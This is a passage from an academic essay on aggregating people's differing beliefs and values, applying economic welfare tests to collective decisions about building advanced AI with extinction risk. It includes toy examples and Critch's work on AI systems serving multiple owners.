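Gayer and colleagues also propose a stricter test, and they illustrate the difference with two parents. A mother whose children want to trade with each other suspects that one of them is mistaken. She applies the no-betting test by asking them for a single consistent account of the facts on which both would gain. A father hears only from his daughter, who is about to trade with a stranger. He applies the stricter test by asking whether the stranger would gain if his daughter's beliefs were right. If not, he thinks she should warn the stranger not to trade.

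The father's standard leads to what Gayer and colleagues call *Unanimity Pareto dominance*, which requires everyone involved to prefer the change under their own beliefs and under everyone else's. With *n* people, this means checking *n*² combinations of one person's utilities with one person's probabilities, so an official needs to know everyone's utilities and probabilities. But the test works for changes made in stages, because two steps that pass always add up to a change that passes.

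Agnes and Barry's deal passes, since both gain whether the chance of success is 30% or 90%. Gayer and colleagues contrast it with a company whose founder has no money to lose but must work 16 hours a day for three years. She puts the chance of success at 90%, and her investor puts it at 30%. He is happy to invest, but he would tell his own daughter not to do what the founder is doing, because a 30% chance doesn't justify three years away from her children.

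Ada is in the founder's position. At Ben's 20% she would expect −9 from building, so the agreement fails. At Ada's 1% Ben would expect 2.9, so he would still support building. If he welcomes her support while trusting his own estimate, he is relying on what he believes is her mistake. The same criticism would apply to the head of an AI company who privately put the risk at 20% and defended the project by citing the support of people who had accepted a 1% risk.

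When everyone ranks the outcomes alike, a unanimous acceptance passes this test exactly when the highest doom estimate is below the lowest acceptance threshold. Averaging people's probabilities cannot reverse an agreement that passes, because anyone who gains under each person's probabilities also gains under any average of them. Under the belief-proof condition in Billot and Qu's *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, these are the agreements that society must follow.

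The test is so strict that it could reject a gamble that was excellent by everybody's values. If people's estimates were as far apart as 0.12% and 20%, their agreement would count only if they were all willing to accept a 20% risk, even if the lower estimate was right.

### Total welfare under every reasonable belief

*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) begins with a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about the filling of a pillow. Joe was 90% sure it was natural, and Bob was 90% sure it was artificial. They bet $100, but they could settle the bet only by cutting the pillow open, and the winner would have to spend $50 on a new one. Each expected to make 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = $35, although together they were certain to lose the $50 spent on the new pillow.

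Brunnermeier and colleagues condemn such bets without deciding who is right, by comparing the total welfare of the people concerned. They treat every weighted average of people's beliefs as reasonable. One option is *belief-neutral superior* to another if total welfare is at least as high under every reasonable belief, and strictly higher under at least one. People's preferences under their own beliefs don't count, so an option can be superior even if nobody prefers it. In the race, total welfare is −4 whoever wins, so mutual restraint is superior even though both powers prefer to race. The no-betting test ranks neither option above the other, because the race fails the test and neither power prefers restraint.

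For Ada and Ben, building changes total welfare by 4 − 60*p*. The change is +3.4 at Ada's estimate of 1% and −8.0 at Ben's estimate of 20%, so the criterion gives no verdict. It can give a verdict only when everyone's estimates are on the same side of society's 6.7% threshold.

| | No-betting test | Everyone's-beliefs test | Belief-neutral criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two powers agree to race | Fails | Fails | Restraint is superior |
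| Ada and Ben agree to build | Passes | Fails | No verdict |
| Cleo and Dev agree not to build | Passes | Fails | No verdict |

Cleo and Dev's refusal to build fails the stricter test because, at Dev's 1% probability of catastrophe, Cleo would gain 1.5 from building. Their total welfare from building is +1.45 at 1% and −0.95 at 5%, which is why there is no verdict. So none of the three tests inherently favours caution over building.

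All three check for conflicts between beliefs, so they miss agreement that rests only on conflicting values. Comparing beliefs would also not be enough to detect the spurious agreement between Kurata and Nakamura's two politicians, who consider the same probabilities plausible.

Brunnermeier and colleagues also consider a variant in which Bob thinks the pillow is probably poisonous, and finding poison would be worth $100 to society. The bet now has a positive total under Bob's belief and a negative one under Joe's, so the test is inconclusive. In such cases, they advise the planner not to intervene in the market. That is sensible for a bet between two people, but for AI, not intervening would let whoever is able to build it decide for everyone else, which is hardly a neutral default.

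They also offer a version that avoids adding up utilities. It calls an option *efficient* if, under every reasonable belief, no alternative would make somebody better off without making anybody worse off. If building and not building are the only options, building is efficient, because Ben gains from it at every risk up to 20%. But if Ada could compensate Ben for giving up AI, both could be better off without it at a 20% risk, because Ben would need only 1 and Ada would avoid an expected loss of 9. Building would then no longer be efficient, and there would again be no verdict. The result therefore depends on whether the people who fear AI can compensate the people who want it.

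Mudekereza's framework extends this approach and always ranks the options. But Mudekereza finds that a planner who worries that everyone's beliefs may be distorted can end up adopting just one person's beliefs. Such a planner treats a mixture of two people's models as a statistical artefact with less evidence for it than for either model. In Ada and Ben's society, that planner would use either 1% or 20%, not a probability in between, and that choice would determine the decision.

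The belief-neutral criterion is more useful where people agree on a total risk but each expects someone else to suffer it. Brunnermeier and colleagues give the example of drivers who know the average accident rate but think that accidents happen to others. AI laboratories could easily make the same mistake. Suppose ten laboratories agree that exactly one of their systems has a fault that will cost its maker 20, and that a test costing 1 per system would find it in time. Each thinks there is a 1% chance that its own system has the fault, so it expects to lose only 0.2 and skips the test. Under every reasonable belief, skipping the tests costs the laboratories 20 in total, while running them costs 10. A regulator could therefore require testing without deciding which laboratory was overconfident.

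### Consenting adults

Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading Motivated by Differences in Beliefs*, objects to this approach. He sees no good reason to stop two investors from trading when they know that their disagreement is their only reason to trade and nobody else is harmed. He finds the ordinary Pareto criterion more persuasive than any rule against taking on risk without an expected gain under a shared belief.

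He also asks why society should respect differences in taste but not differences in belief, since he regards both as personal. An observer cannot tell from a person's choices whether she holds an unusual belief or has a utility that depends on the state of the world, so a trader accused of betting could always reply that she was insuring herself against something she cared about. Regulators would struggle to prove her wrong. Duffie had already argued that they would have trouble separating speculation from useful trading under the Volcker rule, which restricts speculation by American banks.

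The best reply is that people treat beliefs and tastes differently. Gayer and colleagues observe that people will argue about whether a food is healthy, but not about whether someone else "should" prefer carrots to broccoli. People also ask experts for probabilities and change their minds when they see new evidence.

That reply doesn't show that society may overrule a mistaken adult, and Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that someone could believe people should have the final say over their beliefs as well as their tastes. They think the case for regulation is much stronger when institutions manage other people's money. A pension fund, for example, could not justify a poor expected return by saying that it had adopted an unusually optimistic belief on its members' behalf. They imagine a regulator asking the parties to a large financial deal to produce one set of probabilities under which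 they would all benefit. Ministers and the heads of AI companies also take risks for other people, so it would be reasonable to ask at least as much of them.

Duffie sets aside harm to third parties and notes that no recommendation follows from the Pareto criterion when a trade harms someone else. This greatly limits how far his argument applies to AI. Suppose Agnes's company plans to build advanced AI. She and Barry can consent to the funding, but Cleo, who objects, will also face the risk of extinction. Cleo counts as involved because she cares about the result, so the first condition of the no-betting test fails.

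Building AI can fail the test without being wrong. Failure means only that the agreement between Agnes and Barry doesn't settle whether to build it. If some people oppose building AI and others oppose going without it, neither choice can pass a test that first requires unanimity. Duffie's argument applies fully only when everyone affected has agreed, as in Ada and Ben's society of two. In that case it is a strong objection to the everyone's-beliefs test, which would disregard Ada's informed consent because Ben is more pessimistic than she is.

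### Four traders and a theorem

*Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs* attacks the tests from another direction, by asking whether a regulator could apply any such test consistently. Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, consider trades that everyone taking part wants, and require three things of a regulator who has no information of their own about the probabilities:

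- *Unanimity.* The regulator allows a trade if all the traders have the same beliefs.
- *Merging.* If the regulator allows several unrelated trades, each among people who share the same beliefs, the regulator also allows them together.
- *Independence.* If the regulator allows two unrelated trades together, the regulator also allows either one alone.

They prove that the only policy that meets all three requirements is to allow every trade. Four people are enough to show how the proof works. Ann and Bill are the pair from the oil bet. Cai and Djal dislike risk, and each will be nearly penniless in one of the two states.

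| | Wealth if oil is above $100 | Wealth otherwise | Probability of oil above $100 | Change from trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $1 | $1 | 2/3 | +$1 if above, −$1 otherwise |
| Bill | $1 | $1 | 1/3 | −$1 if above, +$1 otherwise |
| Cai | $2 | $0.10 | 2/3 | −$1 if above, +$1 otherwise |
| Djal | $0.10 | $2 | 1/3 | +$1 if above, −$1 otherwise |

Suppose Ann trades with Cai, who shares her beliefs, to insure him against poverty. Unanimity requires the regulator to allow this trade. Bill can insure Djal in the same way, and the merging principle requires the regulator to allow both trades together. But everyone would end up with the same wealth if Ann traded with Bill and Cai with Djal instead. Independence therefore requires the regulator to allow Ann and Bill to trade alone, and that trade is the oil bet. The general proof gives every trader a partner who has the same beliefs and is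 glad to take the other side.

The no-betting test and the everyone's-beliefs test both violate merging. Ann and Bill could not both gain under any shared belief, so the two insurance trades fail both tests when the regulator considers them together, even though Ann and Bill never deal with each other. This is a serious fault in a rule for markets, because one pair of people with unusual beliefs could block trades among thousands of strangers.

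Crès and Tvede test their own view with a hard case. Two people must each decide whether to take a pill. For both of them, either taking it is lifesaving and refusing it is fatal, or the reverse. They hold opposite beliefs about which is true. If one of them consults a regulator alone, the regulator can only wish that person luck. If both come, the regulator knows that one of them is about to die. Crès and Tvede still oppose intervening, and compare the pair to religious believers and non-believers. No single probability that God exists would justify both ways of life, but few people want the state to impose one of them.

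Someone who wants to keep the tests could also question independence. When all four people trade, Cai and Djal have risks they need to share. If they leave, nobody has any risk to insure, and the remaining trade is only a bet. Crès and Tvede reply that it doesn't matter who trades with whom, because the final wealth is the same either way. That is true, but it does matter whether Cai and Djal are present at all.

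### One risk for everyone

The theorem depends on splitting trades up and recombining them. To apply its proof to Ada and Ben, we would need someone who shared Ada's beliefs and could take over her part of the AI gamble while Ben kept his. Nobody can do that, because if society builds AI for Ben, it builds it for Ada too, and she cannot sell her share of the risk of extinction.

The theorem would matter more if countries could contain the risks of their own AI. Suppose everyone in one country resembled Ada, everyone in another resembled Ben, and each country's AI could harm only that country. Each country would unanimously choose to build. The everyone's-beliefs test would reject the two decisions taken together, because the first country would refuse to build if it used the second's estimate of the risk. Crès and Tvede's merging requirement seems right here, since two countries that can't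 affect each other don't need to agree about AI. If either country's AI could kill everyone, the countries would no longer have two separate decisions to merge.

Private bets are also divisible. A cautious investor can stake less than a bold one, or nothing, and if a regulator blocks the bet, both keep what they had. Ada and Ben must both take the AI gamble or both go without it. Refusing it denies a chance of flourishing to people who want the gamble, while accepting it exposes people who don't want it to the risk of catastrophe. A state that has to decide about AI therefore cannot avoid choosing between its citizens' beliefs by leaving everyone alone, although Crès and Tvede are right to worry about a state that interferes whenever citizens disagree.

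Gilboa and colleagues make a similar distinction. They note that a country has to decide for all its people whether to use nuclear power or go to war, and for such choices they point to the averages of the 2004 theorem. They offer the no-betting test for trades that people can make or decline for themselves.

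## Keeping unanimity by giving up a single social probability

A society that averages its members' probabilities will sometimes refuse what they all want. It can avoid this by never forming a probability of its own. It could also use a range of probabilities instead of a single one, but that protects unanimity much less.

### Adding up what each person expects

The simplest rule adds up each person's expected utility from an act, calculated with their own probabilities. Ada expects +0.50 from building AI and Ben expects +1.00, so the total is +1.50 and their society builds it. Cleo and Dev both expect a loss, so their society doesn't. If everyone expects more utility from one act than from another, the first act has the higher total, so this rule never overrules a unanimous preference.

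Defenders of keeping unanimity can say that it respects each person's whole judgement. Ada dreads extinction but thinks it very unlikely, and her decision to accept the gamble reflects both. Averaging combines her dread with a probability she rejects, and so leads to refusing a gamble she accepts.

The rule also avoids the measurement problems of separate aggregation. Its result stays the same if we replace Ada with a double who makes all the same choices but has Ben's doom estimate, or if we describe life after AI in more detail.

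The drawback is that society's choices are not based on any single belief. In the example of the two powers, each puts its chance of winning an AI race at 90% and expects +0.4 from racing. The sum is +0.8, so the rule favors racing, even though the race will leave them worse off by a combined 4 whoever wins.

The rule even favours creating new bets. Suppose society has one bicycle to give away, and Ada and Ben would each value it at 1. Ada puts the chance of a recession next year at 10% and Ben puts it at 30%. Giving the bicycle to Ben if there is a recession and to Ada otherwise has an expected value of 0.3 for Ben and 0.9 for Ada. The total is 1.2, so a society that follows the rule would prefer this to giving either of them the bicycle outright, which has a total value of 1.

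### An AI with two owners

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studied what this means for an AI system that acts for two people, companies or countries with different beliefs. He wanted to make sharing an AI more attractive than racing to build rival ones. He assumed that the owners would want a *Pareto-optimal* policy, meaning that no other policy would be better for one owner without being worse for the other, with each owner judging by their own beliefs.

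He showed that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if it maximises some weighted sum of the owners' expected utilities, each calculated with that owner's beliefs. To see why, plot every policy as a point, with one owner's expected utility on each axis. Because the AI can choose between policies at random, the points fill a shape with no dents. Every point on its outer edge lies on a straight line that doesn't cut through the shape, and the line's slope gives the weights.

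The weights behave unexpectedly once the AI starts to learn. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 20 from half the cake and 30 from all of it. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from sharing.

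A robot that looked at the cake and then maximised a sum with fixed weights could not do this. The colour doesn't affect anyone's enjoyment, so the robot would share the cake if Alice's weight was between one-third and two-thirds, and otherwise give it all to the person with the higher weight. Either way, at least one of them would expect less than 27.

The weights therefore have to change as the AI makes observations. Critch proved that a Pareto-optimal AI multiplies each owner's starting weight by the probability that owner gave to those observations. This resembles Bayes' rule, but it changes how much each owner's utility counts, as well as how much their predictions count.

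Suppose Ada and Ben own an advanced AI together and start with equal weights. Ada thinks survival is 99% likely, and Ben thinks it is 80% likely. If they survive, Ada's weight rises to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.80), or about 55%, and Ben's falls to about 45%. If catastrophe comes, Ben's weight rises to about 95%, but the AI can no longer do anything for him.

Ben has therefore given up influence if they survive in exchange for influence if everyone dies. He could insist on a starting weight of 55%, which would give the two of them equal weight if they survived. That would also be Pareto optimal, because the weights matter only if they survive.

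The trade is more even when the evidence arrives before any catastrophe. If the warning sign appears in safety tests, Ben's share rises to 72%, because he thought the sign more likely than Ada did, and he can still use that share. Good test results raise Ada's share instead. Suppose the AI faces ten separate tests, and Ada gives it a 99% chance of passing each one while Ben gives it 80%. Ada's share reaches 89% if the AI passes all ten, but is 25% if it fails only the last.

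### After the bet is settled

Good forecasting is a reason to trust someone's next forecast, but it is hard to see why it should give their interests more weight. Critch admits the result is a little counterintuitive, but replies that Pareto optimality requires it, because owners who refused to let the weights shift would be passing up a deal they both wanted.

That reply depends on the ex ante Pareto principle, and the cake example shows the problem with that principle. Alice prefers the deal to sharing only if she thinks the chance of red is above two-thirds, and Bob only if he thinks it is below one-third, so no shared belief would make both of them want it. The deal therefore fails the no-betting test for the same reason as the oil bet. Whatever the colour, their utilities will add up to 30, compared with 40 if they share.

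There is still a practical case for such deals. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, argue that two countries that cannot agree on a policy for a shared AI may each build their own, which would leave less time to make either one safe. Overconfidence makes a race attractive, but it also draws countries to a shared system of this kind, because each expects the evidence to support its own beliefs. A bet that decides whose priorities an AI serves could be much less dangerous than a race.

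The countries would have to keep to the agreement after one of them had lost. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built and tested a simple AI agent of this kind. The agent moved around a grid that contained one goal for each owner. The first owner believed every move would work as intended, and the second believed each move had a 20% chance of failing.

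In one run, every move worked, and the agent began by heading for the second owner's goal. After eight successful moves, which were only about 17% likely under the second owner's belief, it turned towards the first owner's goal. In another run, the first move failed. The first owner had considered that impossible, so that owner's weight fell to zero, and the agent went to the second owner's goal.

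Desai and colleagues also simulated what the losing owner would expect at each step. In the run without failures, the second owner remained hopeful until the agent turned, and then expected far less. They note that a losing owner may be tempted to end the cooperation at that point. The agreement is fragile in the same way as Hugo's support for a pledge to pause AI.

Critch lists further problems. The theorem doesn't identify a fair bargain, because serving one owner and ignoring the other is also Pareto optimal. Owners may exaggerate how much a decision affects them. The theorem assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If one has seen evidence that the other hasn't, as with the two laboratories that each find a flaw in a different safeguard, they would do better to share their evidence first.

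### Judging by the worst probability

Society could have many probabilities instead of none. Ada and Ben's society might treat every doom estimate from 1% to 20% as reasonable. It would combine their utilities as before, so building would be worth 4 − 60*p* at each estimate *p*. But it would need a rule for choosing when building is better than not building at some estimates and worse at others.

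*Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (Alon and Gayer, 2016) studies a rule under which society scores each act by its lowest expected utility across the range. Building AI has its lowest expected utility, −8.0, at 20%. Refusing scores zero, so society refuses.

Alon and Gayer derive the range from two conditions, which *Preference Aggregation with a Robust Pareto Criterion* (Li 2022) restates. The first is a version of the restricted Pareto condition. The second is that if everyone considers one event at least as likely as another, society must be at least as willing to bet on the first event as on the second. A society that follows the worst-case rule satisfies both conditions if and only if its utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities and its range contains only weighted averages of individual probabilities.

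The range doesn't have to contain every weighted average. A society that considered only estimates from 4% to 6% would score building at +0.4 and go ahead. To require the full range, Alon and Gayer add a condition they call *social ambiguity avoidance*. If even one person would rather bet on an event with agreed odds than on a disputed one, society must too. Ada would rather bet on a ten-sided die than on AI catastrophe, and Ben would rather bet on a known 85% chance than on AI turning out well. Society must share both preferences, so it bets on catastrophe as if the chance were 1% and on a good outcome as if it were 80%.

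Those figures add up to 81%, and the missing 19% can lead to strange decisions. Suppose a medical research programme costs 1 and brings benefits worth 20 if AI is too dangerous to build, but nothing otherwise. It is worth funding if the risk from AI is above 5%. Society has already rejected AI using a risk of 20%, but it uses 1% to evaluate the research and rejects that too. Yet any single estimate high enough to justify refusing AI (above 6.7%) would also justify funding the research.

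Li derives the full range from a different condition. Suppose there is a reasonable belief under which one act would be worse for everyone than a second act would be under any reasonable belief. Society should then prefer the second act. This condition does not directly settle Ada and Ben's choice, because Ben gains from building at every estimate in the range and Ada loses at the highest. But Li proves that a society that follows the worst-case rule meets the condition only if it uses every reasonable belief, so it must judge the AI gamble at 20%.

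The highest estimate in the range then determines whether society builds. Some published doom estimates exceed 95%, so a society that included everyone's estimate would refuse almost any AI gamble, however few people held the extreme view. Li allows the range to come from elsewhere, such as evidence or expert advice. If advisers gave a range of 2% to 5%, the worst case would be +1.0 and society would build. If they raised the top of the range to 7%, the worst case would be −0.2 and society would refuse.

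Li notes that caution matters most for influential decisions, especially irreversible ones. Extinction is irreversible, but the rule favours refusal here mainly because the example treats the outcome of life without AI as certain. Suppose the range of reasonable beliefs also allowed a 15% chance that humanity would die out some other way without AI's help. Refusing would then have a worst case of −8.4, lower than the −8.0 for building, and the same rule would favour building.

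### Requiring agreement across the range

Under a less drastic rule, society prefers one act to another only if the first has the higher expected utility at every probability in the range. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014), in *Aggregating Tastes, Beliefs, and Attitudes under Uncertainty*, asked how a society using this rule should form its range. Their condition applies when everyone has the same values over the outcomes at stake. If each person then prefers one act to another under every probability they find plausible, society must prefer it under every probability in its range. The condition holds if and only if society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities and its range contains only averages of probabilities that its members find plausible.

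For Ada and Ben, building is worth +3.4 if the probability of catastrophe is 1% and −8.0 if it is 20%, so this rule ranks neither option above the other when applied to the full range of probabilities. The belief-neutral criterion didn't rank them either, and Mudekereza points out that this criterion is a special case of the framework.

Using a range of probabilities doesn't restore the full ex ante Pareto principle either. Ann and Bill both want their oil bet, but a society that counts their dollars equally is indifferent to it at every probability, so no range could make that society prefer the bet.

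Ranges of probabilities can also create a new kind of spurious agreement. Danan and colleagues imagine a country whose fish will die out if the sea warms by 3 degrees or more. Its technology industry sells a mechanism that would protect the fish from such warming but reduce the catch if the warming was milder. If both industries consider any rise from 2 to 4 degrees possible and judge by the worst case, both support the mechanism, the technology industry because it wants the sale and the fishing industry because it wants insurance against a large rise. The fishing industry would stop supporting it if a neighbouring country promised to share its safer waters after a large rise.

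Danan and colleagues call this *spurious hedging*. Support for a national AI programme could have the same structure if one group wants the contracts and another wants protection in case a rival country builds AI first. A treaty with the rival could end the second group's support without changing anyone's beliefs about how AI works.

### When people reserve judgement

People who consider a range of probabilities often can't say which of two acts is better. The usual Pareto principle applies only when everyone has a preference, so it doesn't cover these cases. In 2025, Kurata and Nakamura proposed a counterpart, Pareto\*, that accounts for this indecision. Under Pareto\*, if nobody judges one act to be at least as good as another, society must not either.

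Adding up utilities with equal weights violates Pareto\*. In Kurata and Nakamura's example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, would gain from a reform in different states, so neither judges the status quo to be at least as good as the reform. Averaging their utilities favours the status quo whatever probabilities society uses, which Pareto\* forbids. Kurata and Nakamura prove that, when people's utilities are independent, under Pareto\*, society can give weight to the values of more than one person only if those people all share the same single probability, not just the same range of probabilities.

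They blame spurious unanimity, so they restrict the condition to acts over which people's values agree. Suppose Ann and Bob would *both* gain 30 from the reform in the first state and lose 70 in the second. The reform is then worth adopting only if the first state is at least 70% likely. Ann thinks the chance is between 60% and 80%, and Bob thinks it is between 20% and 30%. Ann is unsure and Bob is opposed, so neither considers the reform at least as good as the status quo. A society that used only Ann's highest figure, 80%, would adopt it anyway.

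To prevent this, whichever plausible probability we pick for each person, society's range must include some weighted average of the picks. If Ada and Ben each have only one estimate, a single average such as 10.5% is enough. But suppose Ada finds everything from 0.5% to 5% plausible, and Ben everything from 3% to 30%. We could then pick 4% for both, and their only weighted average would be 4%, so society's range must include it. The same is true of every other probability from 3% to 5%.

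If their ranges don't overlap, society can use a single probability. Suppose Ada's range runs from 0.5% to 2% and Ben's from 10% to 30%. An estimate of 5% is enough, because it lies between any figure Ada might pick and any figure Ben might pick. The condition therefore makes society uncertain when people share the same doubts, but lets it settle on one number when they firmly disagree. This is strange if society's range is meant to represent disagreement, but it makes more sense if the purpose is to stop a government from being more confident than any of its citizens.

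People can be unsure of their values too. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, apply Pareto\* to people who know the odds but consider several utility functions plausible. Society's set of utility functions must then include some weighted sum for every combination of its members' plausible ones, and this doesn't lead to dictatorship. If Ada's acceptance threshold could be anywhere from 1% to 4%, and Ben's anywhere from 3% to 30%, society's range must include every threshold from 3% to 4%. At a known extinction risk of 3.5%, neither of them can say whether to build, and their society must reserve judgement too.

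### Filling the gaps

A government still has to act when its ranking leaves the options unranked. Danan and colleagues describe one method, which is to score each act by a weighted average of its worst and best expected utilities. For Ada and Ben, building scores higher only if the worst case gets less than about 30% of the weight. In this decision, choosing the weight amounts to choosing a doom estimate between 1% and 20%, which the range was supposed to make unnecessary.

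It seems more natural for society to choose an act if it is better at every probability in the range, and to do what everyone prefers if neither act is. Society would then reject the race, which lowers total welfare whoever wins, but would let Ada and Ben build AI and let Cleo and Dev refuse it.

The combined rule can rank plans in a cycle. This can happen when we add a third plan, Z, to plans X and Y, which Ada and Ben ranked in the opposite order to the sum of their utilities. Under plan Z, there is a 55% chance of flourishing if AI would have ended in catastrophe, and a 0.4% chance of extinction if it would have turned out well. Otherwise, life goes on without AI.

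| | Ada expects | Ben expects | Combined utilities at 1% | Combined utilities at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | −0.02 | 0.32 | −0.002 | −0.04 |
| Plan Z | −0.19 | 0.31 | −0.20 | +0.26 |
| Plan Y | −0.34 | 0.30 | +0.04 | +0.03 |

How Z ranks against X and against Y depends on which probability in the range is used, so the rule follows people's unanimous preferences, and society prefers X to Z and Z to Y. But Y is better than X at every probability in the range, so society also prefers Y to X, and its preferences form a cycle. A government could use the rule to choose between two options, but it would need something else once a third was available.

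### What counts as the status quo

In practice, when the criterion does not rank two policies, the one already in place usually stays. Manski, in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, observes that institutions often favour the status quo, and that a society that does so may never learn whether an innovation would have been better. He explores how societies could learn by dividing people between the old policy and the new one, and adjusting the shares as results come in. That could work for AI tutors or AI diagnosis, but not for a risk of extinction, because a trial on part of the population would endanger everybody.

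If nobody builds Mongin's bridge, the river stays as it was. With AI, doing nothing doesn't leave things as they are, because companies are already developing more advanced systems. So when the social ranking doesn't settle what to do, the default policy depends on what counts as the status quo. If it is the AI that exists today, development stops there, which would require governments to make and enforce new rules. If it is the present course of events, the companies continue, and Ada and Ben's society would end up with advanced AI without ever having judged that it should.

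Deferring to the present course can also waste resources. Suppose a company starts to build advanced AI, and society has no grounds to stop it because its ranking places neither stopping nor continuing above the other. Later, a new government wants to abandon the project. Abandoning it is worth −1, while continuing is worth between +3.4 and −8.0, so society's ranking doesn't settle this choice either, and nothing rules out abandoning the project. Society is then worse off by 1 than if the project had never started, whatever the true risk.

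A better default might be the option that is easier to reverse. A society that refuses to build today can still build in ten years, but it cannot undo extinction. This default favours waiting, even though Ada and Ben both want to build now. But waiting also does irreversible harm, because people will die who might have been saved by medicine developed with AI. Choosing a default cannot settle how much those deaths should count against a risk to everyone, which is a question about values.
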